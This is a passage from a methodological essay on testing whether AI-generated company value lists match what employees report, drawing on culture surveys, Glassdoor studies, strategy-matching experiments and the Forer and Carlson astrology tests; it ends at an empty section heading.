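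For each request, the researchers fixed in advance what the answer had to include and avoid. Nine models broke these requirements in 33.1% of their answers, with error rates ranging from 16% to 49%. Five of the models also answered simpler versions that involved one rule at a time, with error rates of 2–4%.

COPAL has some protection against generic answers. The researchers wrote the requests so that a blanket refusal, the most obvious response that would suit any company, would be wrong whenever part of the answer was allowed. However, they judged each answer only against the requirements of the company the chatbot was serving. Many firms that sell food would have the same rule about medical advice, so a correct answer does not show that the chatbot relied on that company's rules.

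The researchers could easily add a swap test by keeping a company's requests and requirements but giving the chatbot another company's rules. If the error rate hardly changed, the original test would mostly be measuring general good judgement. A sharp rise would show that the chatbot had been using the company's own rules. The fairest version would compare companies in the same industry, as with the delivery companies.

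### Whether a direct test exists

Searches of arXiv and the web found no study that used a language model to write value lists for several organisations, swapped the lists between them and scored the lists against what employees report. Such a study may exist in a journal the searches did not reach, or a company may have run the test without publishing it.

SF Magazine's *Mission Statements Man vs Machine* comes close to a swap test. It had ChatGPT write new mission statements for 22 of the largest companies in the S&P 500, compared them with the companies' original statements, and surveyed 200 American business professionals about them. Mission statements are not value lists, and the originals are official statements rather than employees' reports, but the material would be enough for a simple swap test. Comparing each generated statement with its own company's original covers 22 of the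 484 possible pairings. Comparing the other 462 would show whether the statements could have been written for any of the companies.

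## What employees report, and whether organisations differ enough to be told apart

A swap test depends on the employees' answers as much as on the lists. If employees at two banks report the same values in the same order, even a perfect list for one bank will fit the other equally well. A researcher therefore needs to know how much the workforces differ, and whether the survey is precise enough to detect the difference, before attributing a failed test to the model.

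### Sorting value statements

The best-known survey method is the Organizational Culture Profile, which Charles O'Reilly, Jennifer Chatman and David Caldwell introduced in 1991. Employees sort 54 short value statements into nine categories, from most to least characteristic of their organisation. The categories hold 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 9, 6, 4 and 2 statements, so even an employee who thinks the organisation values everything must choose only two as most characteristic.

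Researchers score the categories from 9 down to 1 and average each statement's score across the members who sorted it. The resulting 54 averages are the organisation's profile. O'Reilly and his co-authors also had people sort the same statements by personal preference, and measured how well each person and the organisation suited each other by correlating their profiles. If a model's list replaces the personal preferences, the correlation is a fit score.

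The fixed categories make the arithmetic simple. In any single sort, the squared distances of the 54 scores from the middle score add up to 202, so the correlation between two sorts is

1 − (sum of *d*²) / 404,

where *d* is the difference between a statement's two scores. Two people who place 40 statements one category apart and agree on the other 14 have a correlation of 0.90. (An organisation's average profile is less spread out than a single sort, so it needs the ordinary correlation formula.)

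The 1991 study used accountants, MBA students and government employees. A good match between a person's preferences and their firm's profile predicted job satisfaction and commitment a year later, and whether the person had left after two years. But this alone doesn't show that the firms' profiles differed, because someone with conventional preferences would match almost any employer and might be content there too.

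O'Reilly, Caldwell and colleagues (2014) provide better evidence of differences in *The Promise and Problems of Organizational Culture*, a later study that revalidated the method with more than 1,000 respondents and applied it to 32 high-technology firms. They found that culture was related to the chief executive's personality, revenue growth, reputation and analysts' stock recommendations. There would be little reason to expect these relationships if the firms' profiles differed only by chance. The firms were all in one broad sector, so the differences were not just between sectors.

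### Official values against employee reviews

In a study in MIT Sloan Management Review, Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull compared companies' official values with more than 1.2 million reviews on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers anonymously. The main analysis covers 444 companies and nine common values: agility, collaboration, customer orientation, diversity, execution, innovation, integrity, performance and respect.

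The researchers gave each of a company's official values equal weight, so innovation counted for 25% at Charles Schwab, which listed four values, and 5% at Quicken Loans, which listed 19. For employees' views, they calculated the percentage of reviews mentioning a value that described it positively. They then ranked the companies within each industry on both measures and correlated the ranks.

All nine correlations were very weak, and those for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity were negative. The correlations for agility and innovation (both p < 0.01) and respect (p < 0.05) were positive and significant, so the article's conclusion that there is no correlation between official values and practice is slightly too strong. The other six were not significant, which with 444 companies means that none was larger than about 0.09 in either direction.

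This study resembles a swap test. Suppose a researcher standardises each value's weights and review scores across companies, and defines the fit between a list and a set of reviews as the average product of the two over the nine values. The average fit between companies' official lists and their own employees' reviews then equals the average of the nine correlations, while the average fit across all pairings of lists and reviews is zero. Correlations near zero therefore mean that companies' official lists would fit their own employees' reviews hardly better than other companies' lists would. A model that copied the official values from a company's website would probably do no better.

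But an official list states what a company considers important, while the review score measures how well employees think the company does. A company might list integrity because it has had a scandal. Before regulators announced in 2016 that Wells Fargo would pay a fine, its employees mentioned integrity 1.8 times as often as those at other large diversified financial firms, but were less than half as likely to mention it positively, according to *Measuring Culture in Leading Companies* (Sull, Sull and Chamberlain, 2019). A generated list with integrity at the top would therefore fit Wells Fargo well if the researcher counted all mentions, but badly if only positive ones counted.

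The same report describes the review data in detail. The average company had 2,182 reviews, equivalent to about 4% of its workforce, all from employees in the United States. Sull and colleagues compare this favourably with political polls, which typically question about 1,000 people. But pollsters choose their respondents, while reviewers volunteer, and a large number of volunteers can still be unrepresentative. Glassdoor does limit employees to one review per company per year, and 21 of 25 other rating platforms had more polarised ratings. The researchers also dropped the 47 company-months in which both the number of reviews and the average rating rose unusually high. (One of the three authors was Glassdoor's chief economist.)

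Even a company with many reviews can have few about a particular value. Only 41% of reviews mention any of the nine values, and 4% mention diversity. The median company had 1,221 reviews, so its diversity score would be based on about 49 of them. If half of those were positive, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points.

### What language models extract from reviews

Finding values in reviews is difficult because employees seldom name them. Nearly 80,000 reviewers in the Culture 500 data discussed integrity, but fewer than 5,000 used the word. Others used terms such as "shady" or "cut corners". Sull and his co-authors spent three years building a dictionary of over 20,000 such terms. Researchers can now give the reviews to a language model instead.

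*Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studies corporate culture through employee reviews, analysts' reports and transcripts of companies' calls with investors. In the January 2025 version, 866,796 of 5.3 million Glassdoor reviews, or about 16%, mentioned culture. That share depends on what the method counts as culture. The Culture 500 researchers, whose topics included perks and benefits, found some element of culture in 93% of reviews.

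GPT-4o mini, which did the extraction, agreed with human annotators on the type of culture in 98.5% of 200 test passages. Those passages came from analysts' reports, but employees' slang may be harder to classify. The dominant type in the reviews was collaboration and a focus on people. If employees mostly write about the same thing wherever they work, a list that starts with teamwork will fit nearly every organisation, which makes it hard to tell organisations apart with a swap test.

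*Measuring Organizational Capital* used synthetic reviews written by ChatGPT to help score over a million Glassdoor reviews, and found that its measure of organisational capital varied both across and within firms. But organisational capital is a single quantity, and a swap test depends on organisations differing in their pattern of values.

The choice of model matters too. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared language models from seven providers on the same transcripts of companies' calls with investors. For corporate culture, a single common factor explained 57% of variance in the models' scores, and rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from about 0.33 to 0.66. Employee reviews might produce more or less agreement, but a researcher should at least check whether a second model extracts the same values.

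Extracting values from reviews can also contaminate the test. If a model reads reviews with the company's name on them, it may find the values it already associates with that company. If the same model wrote the list, this would raise the diagonal of the fit matrix even if the model knew no more about the employees. The permutation test can't detect the problem, because the false match is specific to each company. The researcher should therefore remove names, products and other obvious clues before the model reads the reviews.

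### Subtracting the average organisation

Most profiles will probably correlate whichever method a researcher uses, because most workplaces put similar values near the top. Lee Cronbach pointed out in 1955 that the same problem affects judgements of people. Michael Furr's 2008 framework for comparing profiles separates overall similarity from *distinctive* similarity, which remains after subtracting the average profile.

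The following invented example uses ratings from 1 to 7. The average is for twenty companies in one industry, including companies E and F.

| Value | Average company | Company E | Company F | E minus average | F minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Teamwork | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Speed | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Candour | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
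| Thrift | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The ratings of E and F correlate at 0.85, so the companies look much alike, but their differences from the average correlate at −0.88. Employees at E report more speed and candour than is usual in the industry, and those at F report more teamwork and thrift.

Suppose a model writes the same list for every company, in the average order: reliability, teamwork, speed, candour, thrift. If places score from 5 points for first down to 1 for last, the list has a correlation of 0.95 with both E and F. Another model moves speed above teamwork for company E only. Its list for E has a correlation of 0.97 with E, which is only slightly higher, but 0.77 with F.

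Subtracting the average shows the improvement much more clearly. If the second model's lists follow the usual order on average, its list for E differs from the average list by +1 for speed, −1 for teamwork and 0 for the rest. These differences correlate at 0.64 with E's distinctive profile and at −0.85 with F's. The first model's list doesn't differ from the average, so it has no distinctive fit to measure.

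This method needs a reasonable number of comparable companies. With only two, each company's differences from their average are the exact opposite of the other's, so their distinctive profiles always correlate at −1. The companies being averaged should also be from the same industry, or the researcher will mistake what is typical of banks for what is distinctive about one bank.

### How much of the variation lies between organisations

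Distinctive profiles can still be mostly noise, because employees at the same company disagree and a different sample of them would have produced somewhat different averages. Two intraclass correlations measure how serious this problem is.

ICC(1) is the share of the variance in individual answers that lies between organisations. Suppose individual ratings of thrift have a variance of 2.0 across an industry, and differences between the companies' true averages contribute 0.2 to that total. ICC(1) is then 0.2/2.0, or 0.10. The other 90% of the variance is disagreement among colleagues, including careless answers and different uses of the scale.

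ICC(2) is the reliability of an organisation's average. With *k* employees per organisation, it is

ICC(2) = *k* × ICC(1) / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC(1)).

The averages become more reliable as the number of employees grows, because individual disagreements tend to cancel out:

| ICC(1) | Employees per organisation | ICC(2) | Ceiling on the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
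| 0.02 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 0.02 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The square root of ICC(2) is the expected ceiling on the correlation, across organisations, between a value's survey averages and its positions in the lists. Even if the lists perfectly matched the true averages, the correlation would exceed this ceiling only by chance.

Real samples can easily fall in the lower part of this range. Marchetti and Puranam's *Organizational cultural strength as the negative cross-entropy of mindshare* used Glassdoor text from 2.9 million people at about 95,000 US firms, or about 30 per firm. With 30 people, ICC(2) would be 0.77 if ICC(1) were 0.10, but only 0.38 if ICC(1) were 0.02.

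The ceiling can also be used to check whether noise could plausibly explain a weak result. Six of the nine correlations in the *MIT Sloan Management Review* study were no larger than 0.09 in size. For noise in the reviews to shrink a true correlation of 0.30 to 0.09, the reliability of the review scores would have to be only 0.09, which seems unlikely with hundreds of reviews for most of the values. The study's weak results therefore probably reflect a weak relationship between official values and employees' opinions.

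Each ICC covers one value at a time, so neither reflects the value ranking that all companies share. The ICCs therefore limit a list's distinctive fit more than its ordinary fit score. If every company had the same values, both ICCs would be zero, but a generic list could still have a fit of 0.95 with every workforce.

### Splitting each workforce in half

A failed swap test may show only that the organisations are alike. A researcher can check this by randomly dividing each company's respondents into two halves, calculating a profile for each half, and seeing whether a company's two profiles resemble each other more closely than they resemble those of other companies.

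In an invented industry, the average company's ratings have a variance of 0.60 across the values. A company's true differences from that average have a variance of 0.04, and employees' ratings have a variance of 1.80 around their own company's averages. ICC(1) is therefore 0.04/1.84, or about 0.02. Each company surveys 60 people, so each half of the sample contains 30, and its average ratings have a sampling variance of 1.80/30 = 0.06.

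Two halves of the same company have an expected correlation of about (0.60 + 0.04)/(0.60 + 0.04 + 0.06), or 0.91. Most of this comes from the average profile, which is all that halves of different companies share, and their expected correlation is still 0.60/0.70, or 0.86. After the researcher subtracts the average profile, the expected correlation between two halves of the same company falls to 0.04/0.10, or 0.40.

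The same figures show how well any list could do against all 60 employees:

| List | Expected fit with its own company | Expected fit with another company |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect list for the company | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| A perfect list for the average company | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The largest own-list advantage a researcher could expect here is therefore about 0.06. A model with an advantage of 0.03 would have achieved half of that, even though the number looks small.

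If the two halves of each company's employee answers can be reliably matched to each other, but the lists can't be matched to their companies, the objection fails, because the answers contain enough information to tell the companies apart and the lists have missed it. If the halves can't be matched either, the failed swap test is not good evidence against the lists, because nobody should expect a list from an outside model to succeed where the company's own employees did not.

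The second result, however, could mean either that the companies are alike or that the halves are too small to show the difference. A perfect list would do better than a half, because the list has no sampling error. The researcher should therefore look at ICC(1), which does not rise just because more people answer. If the estimate stays close to zero in a large survey, the companies are probably alike on these values. If it is 0.02, as in this example, the survey needs more employees.

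Organisations may also differ in ways that the value items do not cover. *MIT Sloan Management Review* makes a similar criticism of a popular model that sorts all cultures into four types: clan (family-like), adhocracy (inventive), market (competitive) and hierarchy (controlled). The article points out that the model has no obvious place for integrity or diversity. Two companies could therefore look identical under the model even if employees at one thought their managers were far more honest than employees at the other did.

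If two banks really have the same values, one list can describe both correctly, but neither bank can claim that the list distinguishes it from the other.

It is less clear how often organisations are this similar. Some industries are far apart. In the Culture 500 data, employees' opinions of innovation were 2.51 standard deviations above the industry average in semiconductors and 2.74 below it in regional banks. Wells Fargo shows that one firm can also stand out from its direct competitors, but researchers chose it because of a famous scandal. The 32 technology firms are more representative and suggest that ordinary companies in the same sector do differ. None of these findings gives ICC(1) for the values of close competitors, so a researcher should estimate it from the survey itself.

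### Whose reports count

An average rating can hide disagreement among employees and match no one's view. If half the staff rate attention to detail at 6.5 and the other half at 2.5, the average is 4.5, the same as at a company where half choose 4 and half choose 5. Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues (2014), in *Parsing organizational culture*, call such a culture "warring factions". Their example is a firm where manufacturing and accounting intensely value attention to detail, while research and strategic planning do not value it at all. They therefore treat agreement among members (consensus) as separate from how strongly people hold a norm.

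The researcher should also split the workforce by department, because random halves would each contain members of both factions and so would not reveal them. If accountants at company E resemble accountants at company F more than they resemble E's own researchers, profession matters more than employer. A company whose survey happened to reach mostly accountants would appear to have a distinctive culture, and a list that described accountants would appear to describe the company. Surveying the same mix of departments at every company would prevent this.

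Employees' reviews also differ by site. Martirosvan and Kamdar (2025), in *How Verification Mechanisms Alter Cultural Signals in Employer Reviews*, compared Glassdoor with Blind, an anonymous forum that checks reviewers' work email addresses. For Amazon, 35.3% of Glassdoor reviews gave five stars, compared with 10.3% on Blind, and the average rating was 3.78 on Glassdoor and 3.31 on Blind.

Martirosvan and Kamdar also classified the reviews into the four culture types, using companies that appear on both platforms:

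| Culture type | Glassdoor | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Clan | 41.5% | 35.5% |
| Market | 30.3% | 16.2% |
| Hierarchy | 17.9% | 30.4% |
| Adhocracy | 10.2% | 17.8% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.50, but four categories are too few for that figure to be very reliable. The classifier was also not very accurate, agreeing with at least one human coder on 65% of a test sample of just 20 reviews. The platforms attract somewhat different people, so checking email addresses may not be the cause of the gap. But the gap is large enough that a swap test should not use Glassdoor for one company and Blind for another.

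In reviews on Blind, nearly half of the text about a company's drawbacks fell under hierarchy. An employee who complains about bureaucracy is reporting that hierarchy is strong in practice, not that colleagues value it. A generated list that omits hierarchy could accurately describe what employees want but not how the company works. The survey question, or the instructions to the model that reads the reviews, should specify which of these the researcher means.

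Senior staff may give yet another answer. Li and colleagues found that executives talked most about innovation, collaboration and performance, while employees put collaboration and people first. Executives also tended to credit business strategy for changes in culture, whereas employees credited or blamed the management team. A model whose information about a company comes from its public statements will mostly get the executives' version.

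Even the same source can express different views in public writing than in a survey. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) used a language model to score the concerns that organisations expressed in public consultations, and compared the scores with the same organisations' survey answers. For 38 business associations, the concerns were on average one standard deviation stronger in the texts than in the survey. The gap varied by type of organisation, so it was not just random error. Employee reviews are a different kind of text, but a researcher who used reviews for some companies and surveys for others could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in values.

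For a list meant to describe daily practice, the best default is to survey employees from all departments and levels with the same questions at every company. Executives' answers are still worth collecting separately. If a company's list matches its executives' answers better than other companies' lists do, but matches the rest of the staff's answers no better, the model has probably learned the company's official account of itself.

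## Employees picking their own company's strategy out of six

In *Employees as a vector of strategic intent*, Auger, Devinney and Dowling (2021) showed employees their own company's published strategy alongside those of other companies. On average, only 29% could identify their own company's strategy.

Employees were the raters in this forced-choice identification test, and the result shows how much the meaning of an accuracy score depends on the wrong answers offered. It is not direct evidence about AI-generated value lists, because the test used strategies rather than values, and people wrote them.

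### The matching task

Devinney's *All talk, no action*, an article for general readers, describes a study of employees at 20 major companies in five Australian industries, each dominated by a few large competitors. All the companies had published a corporate strategy and reported every year on their environmental and social policies. Each employee saw six strategy statements and had to say which belonged to their own firm and which to its three main competitors. Employees also did this for an industry they did not work in, so a bank's employees might match statements to mining companies.

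The second exercise is a useful control because the same people act as insiders for one industry and outsiders for another. Differences in how clever the insiders were or how hard they tried therefore can't explain a gap between the two scores.

Auger and colleagues didn't ask employees directly whether they knew the strategy because they wanted to avoid social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. *No One Knows Your Strategy*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a case that suggests this precaution was sensible. At a technology company it calls Generex, 97% of the senior leaders in the company's own survey had said they clearly understood its priorities. Yet just over half of the top team could list at least four of the five official priorities, and three members could list only one.

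Employees picked their own company's corporate strategy out of six statements 29.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. They did no better than chance with its environmental strategy, and their accuracy for the other industry was also close to chance.

The data are more than eight years older than the paper. Holtz's blog post *The woeful state of business literacy on the front lines* discusses the same 29.3%, and readers commented on it in March 2013.

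### How the alternatives change the score

Four of the six statements came from the employee's own company and its three main competitors. The other two probably came from outside the industry, since Auger and colleagues write that the alternatives also included "some other randomly selected organizations".

This lets employees beat chance by ruling out statements from other industries. Suppose a bank employee doesn't know her bank's strategy but can see that two of the six statements are about mining and groceries. If she guesses among the other four, she will be right 25% of the time. The 25% is calculated from this example, not a finding of the study. But guessing this way would account for 8.3 of the 12.6 percentage points by which employees beat chance, or about two thirds.

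Other sets of six statements would make the shortcut more or less useful:

| Statements shown with the employee's own | Accuracy with no knowledge | Accuracy when recognising only the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Five from other industries | 16.7% | 100% |
| Three from competitors, two from other industries | 16.7% | 25% |
| Five from competitors | 16.7% | 16.7% |

An accuracy of 90% would be unimpressive with the alternatives in the top row but remarkable with those in the bottom row, even though the chance level is the same for both.

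The shortcut also affects estimates of how many employees really knew their company's strategy. If everyone who didn't know it guessed among all six statements, a score of 29.3% implies that about 15% knew it. If they guessed among four, only about 6% knew it.

However, the study's other results suggest that not all employees used this shortcut. If the set for the other industry also contained two statements from elsewhere, a bank employee who could tell mining from groceries should have reached 25% there as well, but scores were near 16.7%. The results for environmental strategies are also hard to explain this way. A mine and a bank affect the environment very differently, so one might expect their statements to be easy to tell apart, yet employees did no better than chance even for their own company.

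Insiders may still recognise their own industry's language more readily than outsiders do. The 25% is therefore best treated as the most that recognising the industry could contribute by itself, and the true figure may be much smaller.

Knowing which wrong statements employees chose would help to settle this. Auger and colleagues used a discrete-choice model, which estimates how much each feature of an option makes people more likely to choose it. In a simple version, each statement has a weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of all six. If the competitors' statements and the two from other industries each have a weight of 1, the statement from the employee's own company needs a weight of 2.07 to be chosen 29.3% of the time, because 2.07/7.07 is about 0.293. If employees always rule out the other industries, those two weights fall to zero, the competitors'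 weights stay at 1, and the company's statement needs a weight of only 1.24.

These weights are illustrations, not the paper's estimates, but they predict different mistakes. If employees couldn't recognise their industry at all, about 42% of all answers would wrongly pick a competitor's statement and 28% a statement from another industry. If they always recognised it, all the mistakes, about 71% of answers, would be competitors' statements. Similar tests on value lists should report how many mistakes are of each kind.

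Devinney gives only percentages, but the number of employees also matters. A sample of 100 would be enough to show that 29.3% is better than 16.7%. Showing that it is better than 25% would take about 390, assuming independent answers. Employees of the same company are all looking for the same statement, which may be unusually easy or hard to recognise, so 390 employees from 20 companies provide less information than 390 independent answers would.

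### Elimination and popular answers

Employees matched four companies to one set of six statements, so they could use elimination. For example, an employee of one bank who used to work for its three competitors might recognise all their strategies. That would leave three statements for her current bank, and a guess would be right a third of the time. If she could also see that two of these were not about banking, she would pick the right one without knowing anything about her own bank's strategy.

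This assumes that employees can assign each statement to only one company. Even if the rules let them use a statement twice, most probably wouldn't.

Elimination can also make one mistake cause another. An employee who gives her own bank's statement to a competitor has made two errors, since that statement is no longer available for her own bank. A researcher therefore can't treat the answers for the four banks as independent. Suppose employees rule out the other industries and match the remaining four statements to the four banks at random. Of the 24 arrangements, 9 have no correct matches, 8 have one, 6 have two and 1 has all four. The average is still one correct match in four, but nobody can get exactly three right, and a perfect score is far more common than it would be with independent guesses.

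The simplest solution is to ask each person about only one company. If the researcher wants answers about several companies, employees can identify their own company's statement first and then see a new set for each competitor. Otherwise the researcher should score the whole arrangement at once, as the permutation test does.

A popular statement causes a different problem, much as list A did among the delivery companies. Suppose the employees of all four banks pick the same strategy, say to be "the most trusted bank in the country". If each bank supplies the same number of respondents, 25% of the answers are correct. If the bank that wrote the strategy supplies 40% of the respondents, accuracy rises to 40%. Weighting the companies equally brings it back to 25%, which is still above the nominal chance level of about 17% for six statements.

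The researcher can correct for a statement's popularity by checking how often employees of other companies choose it. If 60% of the bank's employees pick the statement about trust as their own company's, but so do 55% of employees at the other three banks, the difference is only 5 percentage points. This is the same comparison as the own-list advantage, but it uses choices instead of fit scores. A full confusion matrix would show the difference for every company.

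### Why employees might fail

A low score may mean that employees don't know the strategy or that the strategies are too alike to tell apart. Holtz, a communications consultant, took the 29.3% result as a sign that the companies were communicating badly. Devinney suggested that many environmental strategies may be so full of "motherhood statements" (claims nobody could object to) that they differ little from competitors' strategies.

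The study offers some support for both explanations. Most employees could not recall their employer making much effort to explain its strategies, and communication mostly meant making brochures and documents available. Companies also explained their corporate strategy more systematically than their environmental one, which fits the difference in scores. But vague environmental statements would produce the same difference.

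Repeating the task with people who have each company's annual report in front of them could separate the explanations. If these readers match the statements correctly, the statements do differ and the employees had not learned them. If the readers also fail, better communication is unlikely to help, because the statements contain little for employees to recognise.

The same check would work for generated value lists, with a summary of each company's employee survey in place of the annual report. Suppose readers given the summaries can match the lists to four banks, but employees of those banks can't. Then the lists contain accurate information about differences between the banks that employees can't see from inside. This is quite plausible, because few people have worked at all four banks and an employee may not know which of her bank's habits are unusual. Failure in a forced-choice test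 with employees is therefore weaker evidence against a list than failure in a swap test, which only requires them to describe their own workplace.

### Recognising a strategy and believing in it

After the matching task, the researchers asked employees to put the strategies into words. Forty percent did so for the corporate strategy, 14% for the environmental strategy, and 7% for the corporate social responsibility strategy.

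More employees described the corporate strategy than had recognised it. If both percentages cover the same people, at least a tenth of all employees, and more than a quarter of those who wrote a description, described a strategy they had failed to pick out. Some of them may have known the strategy in their own words but not in the official ones, and others may have borrowed phrases from the six statements they had just read. Auger and colleagues present the figures as a sign of employees' confidence, so the 40% may not be the share who described the strategy correctly. Still, the two abilities seem to go together. Devinney reports that employees who were better at telling their firm from its competitors were also better at explaining its strategy.

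Neither ability shows that an employee holds the company's values or thinks the company practises them. Someone can recognise "we put customers first" from a poster in the lift and still consider it nonsense. Employees can also put customers first every day without ever having read the poster.

The employees' answers about pay suggest how a company's practice can differ from its official aims. When the researchers asked what determined their pay and appraisals, meeting the company's sustainability and social responsibility goals came last, behind financial and market targets and teamwork. An employee could therefore identify the environmental strategy correctly and still have good reason to say that the company does not act on it.

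*Embedding Strategy* draws on a survey of more than 60,000 employees at a global corporation, who were asked separately how far they understood the company's strategy and how far they accepted it. They may have overstated their understanding, as employees at Generex did. But a matching task can't measure acceptance, because it only shows which statement employees associate with their company.

Devinney found no apparent relationship between a company's performance and its employees' ability to recognise its strategy. All 20 companies performed well, though, so their performance may have varied too little to reveal one.

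### Choosing lists and raters for a value test

For generated value lists, the alternatives should come from the same sector, like the four delivery companies, and preferably from companies of similar size and type. If raters see the lists of four retail banks without names and must pick out bank A's, they have a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Lists from a mine or a hospital are still useful as a separate test of whether raters are paying attention.

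The raters should include people with different kinds of knowledge. The table gives two invented sets of results for bank A:

| Raters | Correct, first set | Correct, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A's employees | 45% | 45% |
| Employees of the other three banks | 43% | 27% |
| People outside banking | 26% | 26% |

Bank A's employees are equally accurate in both sets. In the first, employees of rival banks do almost as well, so the list probably reflects bank A's reputation in the industry, for instance for aggressive lending. In the second, the list contains something that bank A's employees recognise and almost nobody else does. Auger and colleagues' design would allow a similar comparison, since employees matched both their own company's strategy and those of its competitors.

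Even the second set could be explained by employee training. If the model learned bank A's official values from its website, the list may repeat phrases that employees know from training. Devinney found that employees seemed better at recognising their firm's goals when the firm provided more direct training. Documentation on how to carry out the strategy mattered most, not statements of mission or values. High accuracy could therefore reflect a good training programme rather than an accurate description of daily work.

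The researcher can reduce this problem by rewriting all the lists in the same plain style and removing slogans. Distinctive ideas that employees know only from training will remain, so a separate round with the bank's official values, rewritten in the same way, is also worth running. If employees recognise the official values more easily than the generated list but say the generated list describes their work better, it probably includes something the official values leave out.

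In Devinney's account, middle managers understood the strategy better than lower-level staff. A bank with more managers in its sample could therefore appear to have a more recognisable list.

Employees should rate how well each list describes their daily work before they try to identify their own bank's list. Otherwise, an employee who has decided that a list belongs to her bank may rate it higher for that reason alone.

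## Astrologers matching charts to people: a forced-choice test and its controls

Employees may rate a list of values highly because it would suit any organisation, even when they have no idea whose it is. Descriptions of people have the same problem, as the psychologist Bertram Forer showed in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave the 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). One student gave it a 2, four gave it a 3, eighteen a 4 and sixteen a 5, for an average of 4.26.

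All 39 sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book. One of them was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and 38 students marked it as true. Psychologists now call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. In a swap test, the sketches would have an own-list advantage of zero, since swapping identical texts changes nothing.

Forer argued that people differ in how much of a trait they have, not in whether they have it. A statement that leaves out the amount is true of nearly everyone, and readers recognise the trait in themselves without noticing it in others. In much the same way, an employee who has worked at only one bank can recognise a value in that bank without noticing that other banks share it.

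How students rated the sketch also had little to do with how they rated the questionnaire. The most critical student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4. Employees could likewise reject half of a generated list and still say in a survey that the AI tool works well. Forer thought that judging statements one at a time would be less misleading than an overall rating, though his students still accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average. He considered it necessary to have a set of predictions that differ from client to client.

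### Carlson's two tests

A forced choice removes the advantage of statements that suit everyone, because they also suit the people in the other descriptions. Shawn Carlson, then a physics student at Berkeley, used this method to test astrology and described the experiment in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983), which *Nature* published as *A double-blind test of astrology* (1985).

An astrologer's main tool is the natal chart, a map of the Sun, Moon and planets at the time of someone's birth. In one part of the experiment, astrologers wrote readings of volunteers' charts, and each volunteer tried to pick their own from three. In the other part, astrologers received a chart and three profiles from the California Personality Inventory, a questionnaire with 480 true-or-false items that scores people on 18 scales. They had to pick the chart owner's profile. In both parts, a random guess had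 a one in three chance of being right.

Carlson's astrological advisers approved the design and predicted that at least half the choices would be correct. Carlson decided beforehand that he would accept the astrologers' claim only if the result was at least 2.5 standard deviations above chance, and reject it only if the result was at least 2.5 below their prediction. Anything else would count as inconclusive. He chose the number of volunteers so that the two hypotheses would be four standard deviations apart:

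*n*/2 − *n*/3 = 4 × √(*n* × 1/3 × 2/3), which gives *n* = 128.

Only 83 volunteers finished, which reduced the distance to 3.2 standard deviations.

The test was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which answers were correct. An assistant gave every volunteer a code number, and Carlson's supervisor kept the key until all the data were in. The readings followed a fixed format and left out ages and references to the chart. Carlson also excluded anyone who already had a natal chart, because they might recognise their reading from an earlier one.

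Each member of a comparison group saw the same three readings as a volunteer with the same star sign, but none of the three was the member's own. If a reading was popular because it was flattering or matched what people had read about their sign, the comparison group would tend to choose it too.

| Task | Correct first choices | Same choice in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers picking their own chart reading | 28 of 83 (33.7% ± 5.2) | 42 of 94 (44.7% ± 4.9) |
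| Volunteers picking their own inventory profile | 25 of 56 (44.6% ± 6.3) | 21 of 50 (42.0% ± 6.6) |
| Astrologers matching a profile to a chart | 40 of 116 (34.5% ± 4.4) | none |

The volunteers picked their own readings at almost exactly the chance rate. The comparison group picked the volunteers' readings more often than the volunteers themselves did, at 2.3 standard deviations above chance. Carlson attributed this to a statistical fluctuation.

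### When people cannot pick out their own profile

The first row alone doesn't show that the readings contained nothing true about the volunteers, because they also had trouble recognising their own inventory profiles. Carlson gave them three profiles and asked them to choose their own, which came from their answers to 480 questions. They were right 45% of the time, 1.8 standard deviations above chance. Comparison volunteers, who had no profile of their own in the set, chose the same profiles 42% of the time. Self-knowledge therefore added about 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.

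Carlson drew no conclusion from the chart readings because volunteers who can't recognise a description that contains information about them would fail to pick out their own readings however well astrology worked. He suggested that people may have trouble reading the profile graphs, may deny unwelcome traits or may not recognise accurate descriptions of themselves. At his request, the inventory's author, Harrison Gough, searched the literature for an experiment showing that people can recognise such descriptions, and found none.

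However, the control was too small to show that the volunteers lacked the ability. The upper 95% limit on their accuracy was 57%, so the result was consistent with the 50% that the astrologers had predicted for the readings. At a true rate of 50%, a sample of 56 would pass Carlson's threshold only about 55% of the time. The control also used a different format, and a volunteer might fail to recognise a graph of 18 scores but succeed with a page of prose.

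A later experiment, Wyman and Vyse's *Science versus the stars* (2008), got a clearer result. It gave 52 students two pairs of summaries, one from a personality questionnaire and the other from a computer program that interprets natal charts. Each pair contained the student's own summary and someone else's. The students identified their own questionnaire summaries more often than chance, but not their astrological ones. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2012), in *Psychology vs Astrology*, puts their success rate on the questionnaire summaries at about 80%, against 50% for guessing.

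The same students succeeded at a similar task, which makes their failure with the astrological summaries much more informative. Their accuracy ratings alone would not have been enough, since Wyman and Vyse found a Barnum effect in the ratings of both kinds of summary.

### Why the test needs a positive control

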